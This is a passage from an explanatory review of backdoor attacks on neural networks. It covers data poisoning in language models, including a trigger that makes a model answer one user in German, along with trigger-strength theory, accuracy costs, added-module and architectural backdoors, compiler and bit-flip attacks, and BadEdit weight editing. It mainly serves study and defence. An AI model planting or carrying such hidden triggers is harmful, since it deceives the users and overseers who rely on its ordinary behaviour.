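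Language models behaved similarly. In one experiment, a copy of the model was instructed to answer in German and wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but training on them can still teach a model with the same starting weights to answer in German. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered Michael in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the instruction, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered the other users in German. Without the clean lists, even 20 times as many poisoned ones made it answer him in German at most 4% of the time.

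They also held the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poison rate. The German backdoor worked most often, 58.7% of the time, when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and never when none or all of them were. The most effective poison rate and the success rate it produced varied between repeated experiments. The backdoor still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and the clean examples had to resemble them. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect.

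These results qualify the finding that a backdoor needs a near-constant number of poisoned examples, but they don't overturn it. In Souly and colleagues' experiments on Llama, every poisoned request had a clean counterpart, which was a harmful request without the trigger that the model was supposed to refuse. The training data therefore always contained the contrast, and the additional clean data was of a different kind. A large web corpus also contains plenty of contrast, so an attacker who poisons one doesn't have to supply it. The need for contrast matters more to a defender who trains a model on a suspicious batch of data to see what the data does, because the batch may appear harmless until somebody mixes it with clean examples.

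### Fewer examples, stronger trigger

None of these experiments systematically varied the strength of the trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how much stronger the trigger must be when the attacker poisons a smaller share of the data. Their model has two equally large classes of data points, each forming a Gaussian cloud (a bell curve in many dimensions) around its own centre. The attacker takes a share π of one class, moves those points a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the other class's label. The distance α is the strength of the trigger. Because only one class contains poison, the poison rate for the whole dataset is π/2.

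The network is a single quadratic neuron:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The sign of f(x) gives the label. The term w·x is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, and on its own it can only produce a straight boundary between the classes. The next term is the square of how far the input lies along a direction u, called the feature, scaled by β. The last term, c, is a constant. Training sets w, β and c to minimize the squared error.

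Seddik and Seddik compare fixed features with learned features. With fixed features, β is zero and the neuron is a linear classifier, which stands in for a network whose inner layers hardly change during training. With learned features, u points in the direction that best detects the trigger. In both cases, the trigger's direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, and poisoning leaves clean accuracy unchanged to first order in π.

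The required strength follows from how hard the trained neuron pushes a triggered input towards the target label:

- Fixed features: training tilts w by an amount proportional to πα, the share of poisoned points times the distance they moved. A triggered input has moved the same distance α, so the push is proportional to πα × α = πα².
- Learned features: training gives β a size proportional to πα². The neuron squares the input's distance along the trigger direction, which contributes another α², so the push is proportional to πα² × α² = πα⁴.

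To keep the push constant as π shrinks, the trigger strength α must grow as π^(−1/2) with fixed features and as π^(−1/4) with learned ones. Cutting π a hundredfold therefore requires a trigger 10 times as strong with fixed features and about 3.2 times as strong with learned ones. The table shows this trade-off for a 90% success rate and a classifier with 93% clean accuracy, using the formulas for small π. Strength is measured in standard deviations of the ordinary variation along the trigger direction.

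| Poisoned share of one class, π | Strength with fixed features | Strength with learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

No trigger in this model works every time. As α grows, the attack success rate approaches a ceiling, which for small π is

Φ((1 + S²)/S)

where S is the distance from a class's centre to the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The clean examples force the neuron to keep using the difference between the classes. Random variation along that direction lets a few triggered inputs keep their original label however strong the trigger is. Learned features do not raise the ceiling but reach it with a weaker trigger. In practice it is hardly a constraint. For the classifier in the table (S = 1.5) it is 98.5%, and since (1 + S²)/S is never less than 2, it cannot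 fall below 97.7%.

Seddik and Seddik checked the formulas on three pairs of image classes: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4 on all three pairs. With π at 1% and α at 1, the attack on the MNIST pair succeeded 97% of the time with learned features and 15% of the time with fixed ones.

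However, the neuron trained on artificial data instead of the images. The researchers measured each collection's averages and variation, then drew 10,000 points from Gaussian clouds with the same statistics, so the test could not reveal errors that arise because real images are not Gaussian. The test also covered only values of π from 1% to 36%, a narrower range than the hundredfold cut in the example. As a further check, the researchers trained a neural network with its features either frozen or free to change. The network with free features needed a weaker trigger at every value of π, which supports the direction of the result.

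The model also has only one neuron and two classes, and the calculation gives the neuron the best feature direction instead of having it learn one. When gradient descent also trained this direction u, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. The theory assumes unlimited data, so it includes the poisoned share of the data but not the number of examples.

This last simplification limits how much the model can explain about language models. Seddik and Seddik present it as a possible mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found. But if that number stays fixed while the corpus grows from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens, the poison rate π falls by a factor of about 22, and the learned-feature formula then requires a trigger about 2.2 times as strong. Souly and colleagues used the same kind of trigger throughout, and it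 worked as well on the largest corpus as on the smallest. The model explains why a lower poison rate may require a smaller increase in trigger strength than a linear analysis predicts, but not why it should require almost no increase.

It is also unclear what α would mean for text, because a word is either present or absent, whereas an attacker can make a patch gradually brighter. Hu and colleagues' two triggers had average success rates of 10.5% and 92.7% at the same poison rate and model size. But one was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task and the other was a natural part of the user's request, so they differed in much more than strength.

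## What a backdoor does to ordinary accuracy

Poisoning can lower a network's clean accuracy because poisoned labels contradict clean ones, learning the trigger changes weights that the ordinary task also uses, and some ordinary inputs resemble the trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor.

### Where the damage comes from

If some clean images also contain the trigger, their labels conflict with those of the poisoned images. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is lowest when the network's probabilities match the proportions of the labels in the data. Suppose that clean images with the trigger make up 2% of a dataset, and that poisoned images which otherwise look the same make up 1%. The best fit gives the target label a probability of one third for these images, so the network still predicts the correct label and the attack fails. With 4% poison, the probability rises to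 two thirds, so the attack works but the network also gets the clean 2% wrong. A trigger too faint for the network to detect has a similar effect, because the poisoned images then look like ordinary images with wrong labels.

Damage to shared weights is harder to observe. In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) built 3,460 image classifiers, about half of them with backdoors, and compared them. They found that a backdoor can reduce a classifier's average margin, which is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes. A smaller margin doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, since an input can move closer to the boundary without crossing it. But models trained with about half their data poisoned did poorly on clean images, and the team settled on poison rates of 15% to 20%.

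Edraki and colleagues report similar average accuracy for the clean and backdoored models in their collection. However, they treated a backdoored model as invalid if its accuracy was not close to a clean model's, giving a gap of 2 percentage points as an example. The collection therefore shows that backdoored models can have near-normal accuracy, but not how often poisoning produces one that does. An attacker who trains the model can apply the same test before handing the model over.

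The cost of accidental activation is easier to calculate. In the idealised formula of Tang and colleagues, a detector h switches the output from the normal model f to the attacker's label. Assume that f is undamaged and that h fires on a share q of clean inputs, regardless of their class. With k equally common labels and a normal accuracy of a, the loss is

lost accuracy = q × (a − 1/k)

because 1/k of the affected inputs belong to the target class anyway and still get the right answer. If h fires on 1% of clean inputs, a ten-label classifier with 92% accuracy loses 0.82 points. The loss can never exceed q, so a trigger that almost never appears in clean data costs almost nothing in this way.

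### Why the damage is often small

A rare trigger moves inputs into a region where clean data rarely fall, so a network can give any answer there without affecting its clean accuracy. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out when such a region is available. They consider two-label problems that at least one classifier open to the learner solves perfectly. A problem's memorization capacity is the largest number of non-overlapping sets of inputs that the learner could label in any way while still classifying ordinary data correctly with probability 1.

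Suppose a linear classifier takes inputs with three coordinates, and the third is always zero in ordinary data. Changing the weight on the third coordinate doesn't affect any ordinary answer, because that weight is multiplied by zero. An attacker can therefore use it for a backdoor whose trigger makes the third coordinate non-zero. If inputs have d coordinates but ordinary data occupy only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. With enough spare dimensions, a randomly chosen trigger works, so the attacker need not know how the data are distributed.

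Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible if the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets of inputs that an allowed trigger can produce. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is proportional to

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

where V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the learner is, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula. This agrees with the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues later measured in language models, though the theorem covers only two-label classification. If the capacity is at least k, the attacker can plant k triggers at once.

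If the capacity is zero, no attack meets the theorem's criteria. One such case is a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin and whose ordinary data fill a convex region that extends in every dimension. But the criteria require the backdoored classifier to be right on ordinary data with probability 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out attacks that lose half a percentage point of accuracy.

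Seddik and Seddik calculate how large such a loss is. Their Gaussian model, with a share π of one class (the source class) poisoned, gives

clean accuracy = Φ(S) + terms of order π²

where Φ(S) is the accuracy without poisoning. For a fixed trigger strength, halving a small π cuts the loss to about a quarter.

The first-order terms cancel because the two classes lose and gain equally. Poisoning moves the boundary slightly towards the source class. The honest boundary lies midway between the classes, where both are equally dense, so a small move makes as many source points wrong as it makes target points right. To first order, with φ for the normal density, the accuracies are

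source class: Φ(S) − π φ(S)(1 + S²)/S
target class: Φ(S) + π φ(S)(1 + S²)/S

For a classifier with 93.3% clean accuracy (S = 1.5), the shift is about 0.28π. At π = 1%, accuracy on the source class falls to 93.0% and accuracy on the target class rises to 93.6%, while the average hardly changes. In the *BadNets* traffic-sign experiment, accuracy on the target class instead fell by 3.6 to 12 points, so this calculation can't explain that loss.

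The order-π² result also depends on keeping the trigger strength fixed. An attacker who poisons less data needs a stronger trigger to keep the same attack success rate. With fixed features and a 90% success rate, the exact formulas of Seddik and Seddik give an accuracy loss of about 0.12 points at π = 1%, which requires a trigger strength of 25, and about 0.0012 points at π = 0.01%, which requires a strength of 251. Both losses are tiny, but at a constant success rate the loss shrinks in proportion to π rather than π².

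Whether this loss remains depends on whether clean data vary in the trigger's direction. In the three-coordinate example they never do, so putting weight on that direction doesn't reduce clean accuracy. In the Gaussian model, clean data vary in every direction, so any weight on the trigger's direction adds some noise to the classifier's score for clean inputs and pushes a few of them across the boundary. Real data contain both kinds of direction. For example, clean images of handwritten digits never vary in the corner pixels that Gu and colleagues used as a trigger.

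Seddik and Seddik also measured clean accuracy in their simulations, with π between 1% and 5% and three trigger strengths. For each dataset and type of neuron, accuracy varied by no more than one percentage point. They report accuracy only to the nearest percentage point, so the measurements are consistent with the formula but too coarse to test it.

More generally, we should expect small losses. If a classifier is already as accurate as its design allows, small changes to its weights have no first-order effect on accuracy, just as a short step from the top of a hill hardly changes one's elevation. Trained networks are rarely exactly at that maximum, so a small change may also raise accuracy.

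### Several target labels

An attacker who wants to choose among several wrong answers needs a different trigger for each target label. Tang and colleagues tested how well *BadNets*-style poisoning works with multiple triggers on a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 labels and a celebrity-face dataset with 83. The original networks were 97.0% and 87.9% accurate.

| Target labels | Traffic signs: attack success | Traffic signs: accuracy lost (points) | Faces: attack success | Faces: accuracy lost (points) |
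|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 0.3 | 98.4% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 96.5% | 0.5 | 87.9% | 4.4 |
| 4 | 67.8% | 1.0 | 76.2% | 4.7 |
| 8 | 52.3% | 2.4 | 57.1% | 5.9 |

Tang and colleagues used these results to argue for their own method of attaching a separate network, so their comparison deserves a close look. To poison a single label, they added a set a fifth the size of the original training data, a poison rate of about 17%. If they used the same amount for each of eight labels, they trained on about 56,000 poisoned traffic signs and 35,288 clean ones, a poison rate of 62%, which few attackers would need.

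Tang and colleagues suggest that the large amount of poison caused the fall in attack success. That amount could well explain the lost accuracy, but it explains the failed attacks less convincingly, since more poisoned examples usually make a trigger easier to learn. The network may instead have had trouble telling the triggers apart. *FFCBA* (2025) proposes a clean-label attack on many labels at once, and one of its design requirements is that triggers for different classes differ enough for the model to match each one to its label.

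The loss on faces was already 3.4 points with one target label, compared with 0.3 on traffic signs and 0.6 on a larger face set. Tang and colleagues conclude that poisoning does more harm to classifiers for large datasets, but their figures hardly support this. The set with the largest loss had the fewest training images of the three, 13,838, or about 167 per label. The larger face set had 375,645, about 293 per label, and the traffic signs had about 821 per label. A shortage of clean examples for each label is at least as plausible an explanation, though the three networks also differed in design and image size.

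Later attacks on many labels succeeded far more often. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) reports success rates close to 100% on several network designs for an attack with multiple triggers and targets. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) made every label a target and used a poisoning rate of 50%. For comparison, it tested an ordinary patch attack extended to many labels, the closest later counterpart to the experiment in the table. On the same German traffic signs, the patch attack succeeded 99.3% of the time across all labels and reduced clean accuracy by 5.1 points, about twice the loss Tang and colleagues found with eight labels. Across four datasets, its success rate ranged from 95.1% to 99.6% and its accuracy loss from 2.2 to 5.8 points.

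The main method in *Marksman Backdoor* uses a function that produces a trigger for each image and chosen target label. It succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on all four datasets, with reported accuracy losses of 0.1 to 0.7 points. These small losses are slightly uncertain, because adding each loss back to the final accuracy should give the same starting accuracy for every attack, but on two of the datasets the results differ by 0.7 to 0.8 points. Even so, two attacks with the same poison rate and number of target labels reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Neither heavy poisoning nor a large number of targets makes a large loss unavoidable, and the loss depends a good deal on how the triggers are designed.

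### Recent measurements with one target label

Wang and colleagues poisoned three kinds of network as a baseline for their own method, which edits weights directly. These were a small language model that classified news articles, a ResNet-18 that classified photographs from CIFAR-10 (a standard dataset with ten labels), and a small fully connected network that classified handwritten digits. The researchers started from a model already trained on clean data and trained it further on poisoned data. For the two image models, they poisoned 5% of the training examples.

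| Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success | False trigger rate before | False trigger rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, full fine-tuning | 94.79% | 94.02% | 100% | 0.70% | 1.25% |
| Language model, LoRA | 95.35% | 94.86% | 100% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.96% | 90.67% | 94.58% | 1.11% | 1.82% |
| Digit network | 94.99% | 95.19% | 99.82% | 0.61% | 0.53% |

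The losses are 0.77, 0.49 and 1.29 points, and the digit network gained 0.20. Wang and colleagues do not report a control in which the clean models received the same amount of further training on clean data. Further training can raise or lower accuracy by itself, so the differences combine its effect with that of the poison. The further training probably explains the digit network's gain, unless the gain is just chance.

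These losses are much smaller than the 3.4 points lost on faces in the earlier experiment, and the poison rate for the image models was about a third as high. Of the four, ResNet-18 had the largest loss of accuracy and the lowest attack success rate.

### When a loss is noticeable

A test set is a sample, so accuracy measured on it varies by chance. If a model's true accuracy is a and the test set has n independent examples, the standard error is

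√(a(1 − a)/n)

If a model's true accuracy is 92%, the standard error of its accuracy measured on 10,000 images is √(0.92 × 0.08/10,000), or about 0.27 percentage points. The measured accuracy will usually fall within two standard errors of the true value, between about 91.5% and 92.5%. With only 1,000 images, the standard error is 0.86 points and the range is roughly 90.3% to 93.7%.

Even a user who knew that a clean model would be exactly 92% accurate would need about 12,000 test images for a loss of 0.5 points to equal two standard errors, and about 290,000 for a loss of 0.1 points. The ResNet-18 loss of 1.29 points would be clear on 10,000 images, but on 1,000 it would be only one and a half standard errors.

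The user usually has only another measured accuracy to compare against, and that has its own error. If two models of about 92% accuracy each classify a separate set of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.38 points. Testing both models on the same images is more precise, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If exactly one model is right on 500 of the 10,000 images, the standard error is about √500/10,000, or 0.22 points.

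The cruder calculation for separate test sets puts the accuracy loss at a little over three standard errors for ResNet-18 and about two for the fully fine-tuned language model. The LoRA model's loss and the digit network's gain are both under one and a half standard errors, so either could be due to chance in which examples the test set contains. The calculation also leaves out the randomness of training. Two training runs on clean data that differ only in their starting weights seldom produce equally accurate models, and adding test images does not remove that difference.

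Unlike these researchers, a buyer usually has no model of the same design trained on the same data without the poison to compare against. Someone who receives the poisoned ResNet-18 sees its accuracy of 90.67% but not the clean model's 91.96%, and would accept it if they had asked for at least 90%. Published results for the same design give only a rough guide, because accuracy also depends on the training data, the number of passes through it and the learning rate.

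Measuring accuracy separately for each label can reveal damage that the average hides, as in the 2017 traffic-sign experiment, but each estimate is less precise because it uses fewer test images. With 1,000 images per label and 92% accuracy, the standard error is 0.86 points. A 12-point loss would be obvious if the buyer had a reference accuracy for that label. Without a reference, the buyer would have to decide whether the label was just hard to classify.

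### What the false trigger rate adds

A backdoor can change accuracy and the false trigger rate by different amounts, because accuracy counts all errors and the false trigger rate counts only those that give the attacker's label. In Seddik and Seddik's two-class model, the false trigger rate is the error rate on the source class. It rises in proportion to π, by about 0.28 points at π = 1%, while average accuracy changes only at order π².

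In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the false trigger rate rose by about 79% in the fully fine-tuned language model and 64% in ResNet-18. The absolute numbers are small. Across the 3,990 articles used to measure the language model's rate, false triggers rose from about 28 to about 50.

The rate also helps to show how much of the lost accuracy comes from wrong answers with the target label. Nine-tenths of the CIFAR-10 test images belong to other classes, so a rise of 0.71 points among them adds 0.64 points to the overall error, about half of the ResNet-18 loss of 1.29 points. Extra answers with the target label also account for about half of the loss in the fully fine-tuned language model, but only about 15% with LoRA. The remaining errors involve other labels, as would be expected if training had disturbed features that the ordinary task uses, but the additional training could also have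 caused them.

A clean model also gives some inputs the target label by mistake, so a false trigger rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. The buyer doesn't know the target label but can calculate the rate for every label. The target label's rate in the poisoned ResNet-18 was 1.82%, well above the roughly 1.04% each label would have if the model's errors were spread evenly over ten labels. However, the clean model's errors were not evenly spread either, because some classes look like others and are predicted by mistake more often. A high rate gives the buyer a reason to examine the misclassified inputs for a common feature, but isn't evidence of a backdoor by itself.

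An ordinary test set may contain nothing that resembles the trigger. The false trigger rate then reflects only the model's usual mistakes, not accidental activations like those in the fake-beard attack. Even if none of 10,000 test inputs produces a false trigger, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles a million inputs a day would have about 300 accidental activations daily.

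## Planting a backdoor without training

Poisoning changes a network's weights through training, but an attacker who can reach the finished model, or the code that defines it, can plant a backdoor directly. They can attach extra neurons to a trained network, write the backdoor into the network's design, or alter existing weights. Some of these methods need a few dozen examples, but none needs a poisoned training set. A backdoor in the design takes effect even if the user trains the network on clean data.

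### Adding neurons to a trained network

In *PoTrojan*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2018) inserted neurons into trained networks without changing any of the original weights. An inserted neuron takes one layer's outputs as input and, if it detects the trigger in them, changes what the next layer receives.

The simplest example is a network with five hidden neurons that converts a four-digit binary number into a decimal one. The added neuron is active only for 1111, where it lowers the network's answer from 14.9 to 13.9, so the rounded result is 14 instead of 15. The other fifteen answers stay the same to three decimal places. In a second network, which assigns labels, a similar neuron makes the network label 1111 as 0.

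Zou and colleagues argue that their method cannot raise a network's error rate because it leaves the existing weights alone, but this is true only if ordinary inputs never activate the added neuron. In the small examples, 1111 is one of the sixteen legitimate inputs, and it activates the neuron and makes the network give a wrong answer. For larger networks, the researchers make accidental activation unlikely by having the neuron turn on only when the previous layer produces exactly the value it gives for one chosen input, such as a particular picture. This backdoor is much narrower than one triggered by a patch or a word, because the attacker can't add the trigger to an arbitrary image, and even a new photograph of the same scene would probably fail to activate it.

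The attacker has to be able to add neurons and connections to the model. The attack needs no training if the attacker also has examples of the target label, and only a small amount otherwise. Zou and colleagues assume that the customer receives the model as a compiled program or a chip and can't look inside. Someone who could look inside would find a neuron whose activation function is zero except at a single value, which serves no purpose in an ordinary network.

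Tang and colleagues also left the original network untouched, but they wanted triggers that work on any input. Their TrojanNet is a separate network of 32 neurons in four layers of eight. It reads only a 4-by-4-pixel block at a fixed place in the image. A trigger is a pattern of 11 bright and 5 dark pixels in that block. There are 4,368 such patterns, and each can correspond to a different target label. A final layer combines TrojanNet's output with that of the original network.

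The method that Tang and colleagues call training-free requires no further training of the original network, but they did train the module to recognise the triggers and to output zeros for other patterns and for pieces of ordinary photographs. Since the module learns nothing about the task of the network it will join, the attacker needs none of that network's training data and can attach the same module to many models. In tests of the module alone, it recognised every trigger, and all its outputs stayed below 0.0001 on between 99.85% and 99.98% of patches from five datasets.

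They then attached it to four kinds of classifier and assigned a trigger to every label.

| Task | Target labels | Clean accuracy before | Accuracy lost (points) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 43 | 97.0% | 0.0 | 100% |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 98.2% | 0.0 | 100% |
| Celebrity faces | 83 | 87.9% | 0.1 | 100% |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 93.7% | 0.1 | 100% |

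Poisoning did much worse in the same study once there were several target labels. But TrojanNet's trigger has to sit exactly in the block that the module reads. That is easy in a digital image but much harder with a sticker on a road sign, because a camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles.

### Why a separate module costs so little accuracy

The final layer computes a score for each label from the module's output m(x) and the original network's output f(x):

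score = 0.7 · m(x) + 0.3 · f(x)

When the module's output m(x) is zero, the layer multiplies every score by 0.3, so the highest-scoring label stays the same. When the module detects a trigger with full confidence, the target label scores at least 0.7 and every other label at most 0.3.

The original network therefore works exactly as before, so conflicting labels and disturbed weights cannot reduce accuracy, and only accidental activation of the module can. The module's output exceeded 0.0001 on at most 0.15% of the test patches, which is consistent with the measured losses of 0.0 to 0.1 points. Many of those patches would not have changed the answer, because an output slightly above 0.0001 is far too weak to outweigh the original network.

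Although the answers stay the same, the probabilities attached to them may not. The published design divides the scores by 0.1 and then applies softmax, a function that makes each label's probability proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose that the original network is certain of its answer, so f(x) is 1 for one label and 0 for the rest. With k labels, the combined network then gives that answer a probability of

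e³ / (e³ + k − 1)

This is 32% for 43 labels and 2% for 1,000. Tang and colleagues report that the setting worked well in their experiments, so their program may differ from the formula. If the formula is right, anyone who looked at the ImageNet classifier's probabilities would see that something was wrong.

Tang and colleagues tested the traffic-sign models with two detectors of the time, NeuronInspect and Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small input change that leads to a given label. Both flagged the models backdoored by retraining but missed the one with TrojanNet. They suggest a different test, which computes the smallest input pattern that strongly activates each inner neuron. In a preliminary trial on one TrojanNet neuron, the pattern showed where in the image the trigger belongs.

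Someone who lists the model's layers can find TrojanNet without running either kind of test. A standard image classifier such as VGG16 has one route from the image to the answer, and TrojanNet adds a second, which bypasses the network and joins it at the end. The module is small enough to overlook, with only about 0.01% as many parameters as VGG16, but its connections match no published design. Reese and colleagues say this is why the TrojAI programme concentrated on backdoors in the weights. Most models follow a well-known architecture, so a buyer can ask the seller to justify any departure from it, and checking the network's definition on delivery is fairly simple. The buyer does need to know which design to expect and to receive the model in a form that shows its layers, and the customers in *PoTrojan* cannot see the layers.

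### Backdoors in the architecture

A user who distrusts downloaded weights can train the same network from scratch. This removes any backdoor stored in the weights, including the trained weights of a module like TrojanNet. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a backdoor can survive retraining if it is part of the network's design. The attacker could publish code that defines the network and let others reuse it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that people very often copy such code from public projects, and that even standard networks circulate in several slightly different versions.

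In this design, an extra connection carries the original image past the trainable layers to a point near the end of the network. There, a fixed calculation outputs a very large value if the image contains a small checkerboard pattern, and a value near zero otherwise. The large value overwhelms the output of the trainable layers. The calculation has no trainable weights, so training doesn't alter it. The connection has to start from the image because the attacker can't know what the inner layers will represent after someone else trains them.

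For the same reason, the attacker can't choose the target label. The added value disrupts the last layers, and the resulting label depends on weights that are set only in later training. In one network that the researchers retrained on faces, every image with the trigger was classified as Will Smith. An attacker can use the trigger to make the network fail, but not to make it identify an impostor as a chosen person. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore measure how far accuracy falls when the trigger is present, rather than the attack's success rate for one label.

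They first compared it with two other attacks on CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten labels gives 10%.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned data, as in *BadNets* | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Weights altered by hand | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural backdoor | 80.2% | 10.0% |

For each attack, the researchers trained 50 models and, among those with at least 75% clean accuracy, kept the one in which the trigger caused the largest relative drop in accuracy. The architectural backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points, a little over two standard errors on 10,000 test images.

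Further training made the differences much larger. The researchers fine-tuned classifiers of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. The backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly, the one from hand-altered weights disappeared after a single pass through the data, and the architectural one remained. Next they gave all the networks new random weights and trained them to recognise twelve celebrities. The trigger then had no more effect on the first two kinds of network than on a clean one. In the network with the architectural backdoor, it cut accuracy to about an eighth, which is no better than guessing.

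Training can disable an architectural backdoor if ordinary images activate it. A first version responded to any sufficiently large white area, so some ordinary images set it off during training. Such errors lower clean accuracy, and gradient descent adjusts the trainable weights to reduce them. In some of the designs the researchers tried, the weights learned to produce the same response with the opposite sign, which cancelled the backdoor. The checkerboard version mostly avoided this because the pattern is rare in ordinary images.

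The researchers also used an automated search to try to find architectures that perform worse when a trigger is present. It found some, but the effect was too small to change the networks' predictions, and fine-tuning removed it within a few passes. At least in 2022, designing a useful architectural backdoor evidently took deliberate work.

The backdoor needs a path from the input to the output that training can't change, which makes it durable but also easier to detect. A user can reject any architecture with such a path, look for odd components by eye, or use interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each component can produce. None of these methods requires knowing the trigger. Visual inspection is harder for networks that a search program has designed, since these are already irregular.

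### Later work on architectural backdoors

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reviews the work that followed. When Langford and colleagues retrained a network with an architectural backdoor from scratch on clean ImageNet data, the attack still succeeded 96.2% of the time. The same retraining reduced the success rate of a backdoor planted by poisoning to below 2%. In a user study by the same team, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an extra part inserted into a network.

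This last result suggests that people who read a network's definition without a published design for reference miss an added part more often than they find it. Inspection is simpler when such a design is available, because a program can easily compare the network's layers with it and list the differences.

Inspecting the network's definition also fails to reveal a backdoor added later. In an attack called ImpNet, the compiler inserts the backdoor as it translates the network's description into instructions for a particular processor. The user's code and weights are clean, and accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't change. According to Childress and colleagues, a defender would have to reverse-engineer the compiled program to find the trigger. The attacker needs control of the compiler, and one compromised compiler could affect every model it compiles.

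Architectural backdoors can also expose or change other users' results. Online services often run several users' requests through a model in one batch to save time. Küchler and colleagues designed architectures that pass information between the requests in a batch, so an attacker who shares a batch with another user can read, replace or subtly shift that user's result. Poisoning normally can't do this, because the network's layers process each input separately.

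There is little firm evidence of such attacks in practice. The security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million versions of models on the sharing site Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. Suspected architectural backdoors make up only some of these findings, and Childress and colleagues note that nobody has publicly shown that any of these suspected backdoors responds to a trigger. They also write that a 2024 round of TrojAI tested architectural backdoors, but this conflicts with the programme's final report, in which Reese and colleagues set such attacks aside.

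### Altering weights by hand

An attacker who wants to pass an inspection of the architecture has to use the existing neurons. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin did this in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Their attacker has a trained network but not its training data. The attacker finds neurons that the ordinary task doesn't need and changes the weights around them so that they respond to the trigger and favour the target label.

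The method used 50 to 250 examples. The researchers compared it with poisoning attacks that altered 5% to 20% of the training data, which would be 2,500 to 10,000 images in a set of 50,000. Planting the backdoor took minutes for simple networks and about an hour for a complex image classifier. The method adds no layers or connections, so comparing the network with its published architecture does not expose the backdoor.

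Bober-Irizar and colleagues report worse results for hand-altered weights, which lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 0.2 for poisoning, and made the trigger less reliable. These figures may understate how well the method works, since the researchers were comparing it with an attack of their own. Their selection rule also favoured models in which the trigger did great damage and accepted any clean accuracy above 75%, so a version with a smaller loss may have been available. The backdoor's quick disappearance under fine-tuning is harder to discount, and it suggests that the method suits an attacker whose victim will use the model exactly as delivered.

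### Flipping bits in memory

Rakin and colleagues proposed in 2020 that an attacker could plant a backdoor by changing bits of a network's weights while the network is in memory. Changing even a few bits can have a large effect. If a weight is stored as an 8-bit integer between −128 and 127, flipping its leading bit changes it by 128, about half the range.

The attacker must know the weights, calculate which bits to flip, and have some way of disturbing the memory of the machine that runs the model. Data suppliers and model publishers don't normally have this kind of access. The attack doesn't change the model's file on disk, so the file's cryptographic hash still matches the original, and a defender would have to check the copy in memory. Reloading the model from the file removes the backdoor.

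### Editing a trigger into a language model

Researchers who study how language models store knowledge have developed ways to change a single fact in a model without retraining it. These methods assume that, in the two-layer blocks found throughout such models, the first layer computes a key from the text, such as one identifying a person or a city, and the second returns the value stored under that key. To change a fact, the editor finds the key, works out which value would produce the new answer, and solves an equation for the change in weights that makes the key return that value.

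*BadEdit*, published in 2024, uses model editing to plant a backdoor. It treats the trigger as the subject of a fact and the attacker's output as what the model should recall about it. Unlike an ordinary fact's subject, a trigger has to work in whatever text it appears, so *BadEdit* inserts several key-value pairs for the same trigger. It also includes clean examples to limit side effects.

According to Reese and colleagues, the method needed 15 clean examples and a poisoned version of each. On two older models, GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), the attack success rate was often close to 100%, with a negligible loss of clean performance. The method never runs gradient descent on the model's weights. It uses a short gradient-based search to find the value to store, then computes the rest from the equation. Grimes and colleagues later extended the approach to use topics,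 such as computer science, as triggers instead of particular words.

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the method did much worse on newer models. They tested it on classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and on sorting news articles into four categories.

| Model | Reviews: clean accuracy | Reviews: attack success | News: clean accuracy | News: attack success |
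|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 61.7% | 20.7% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 49.9% | 1.7% | 32.3% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 81.9% | 10.9% | 51.5% | 0% |

These results are weaker evidence against *BadEdit* than they look. Guessing would be right half the time on the reviews and a quarter of the time on the news, so the two edited Llama models could barely do either task. The survey doesn't report their accuracy before the edit, so it's unclear whether the edit did the damage or the models could never do the tasks. It also measures attack success only on inputs that the model had classified correctly, so some of these percentages may be based on few examples.

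Differences in layer design, or a poor choice of which layers to edit, seem more likely than the number of layers to explain why the edit works less well in newer models. The survey suggests that newer models have more layers, which dilute an edit to two of them, but GPT-2-XL has 48 layers and the three newer models have 16, 28 and 36. An attacker probably can't count on the method working on a new model without adjustment.

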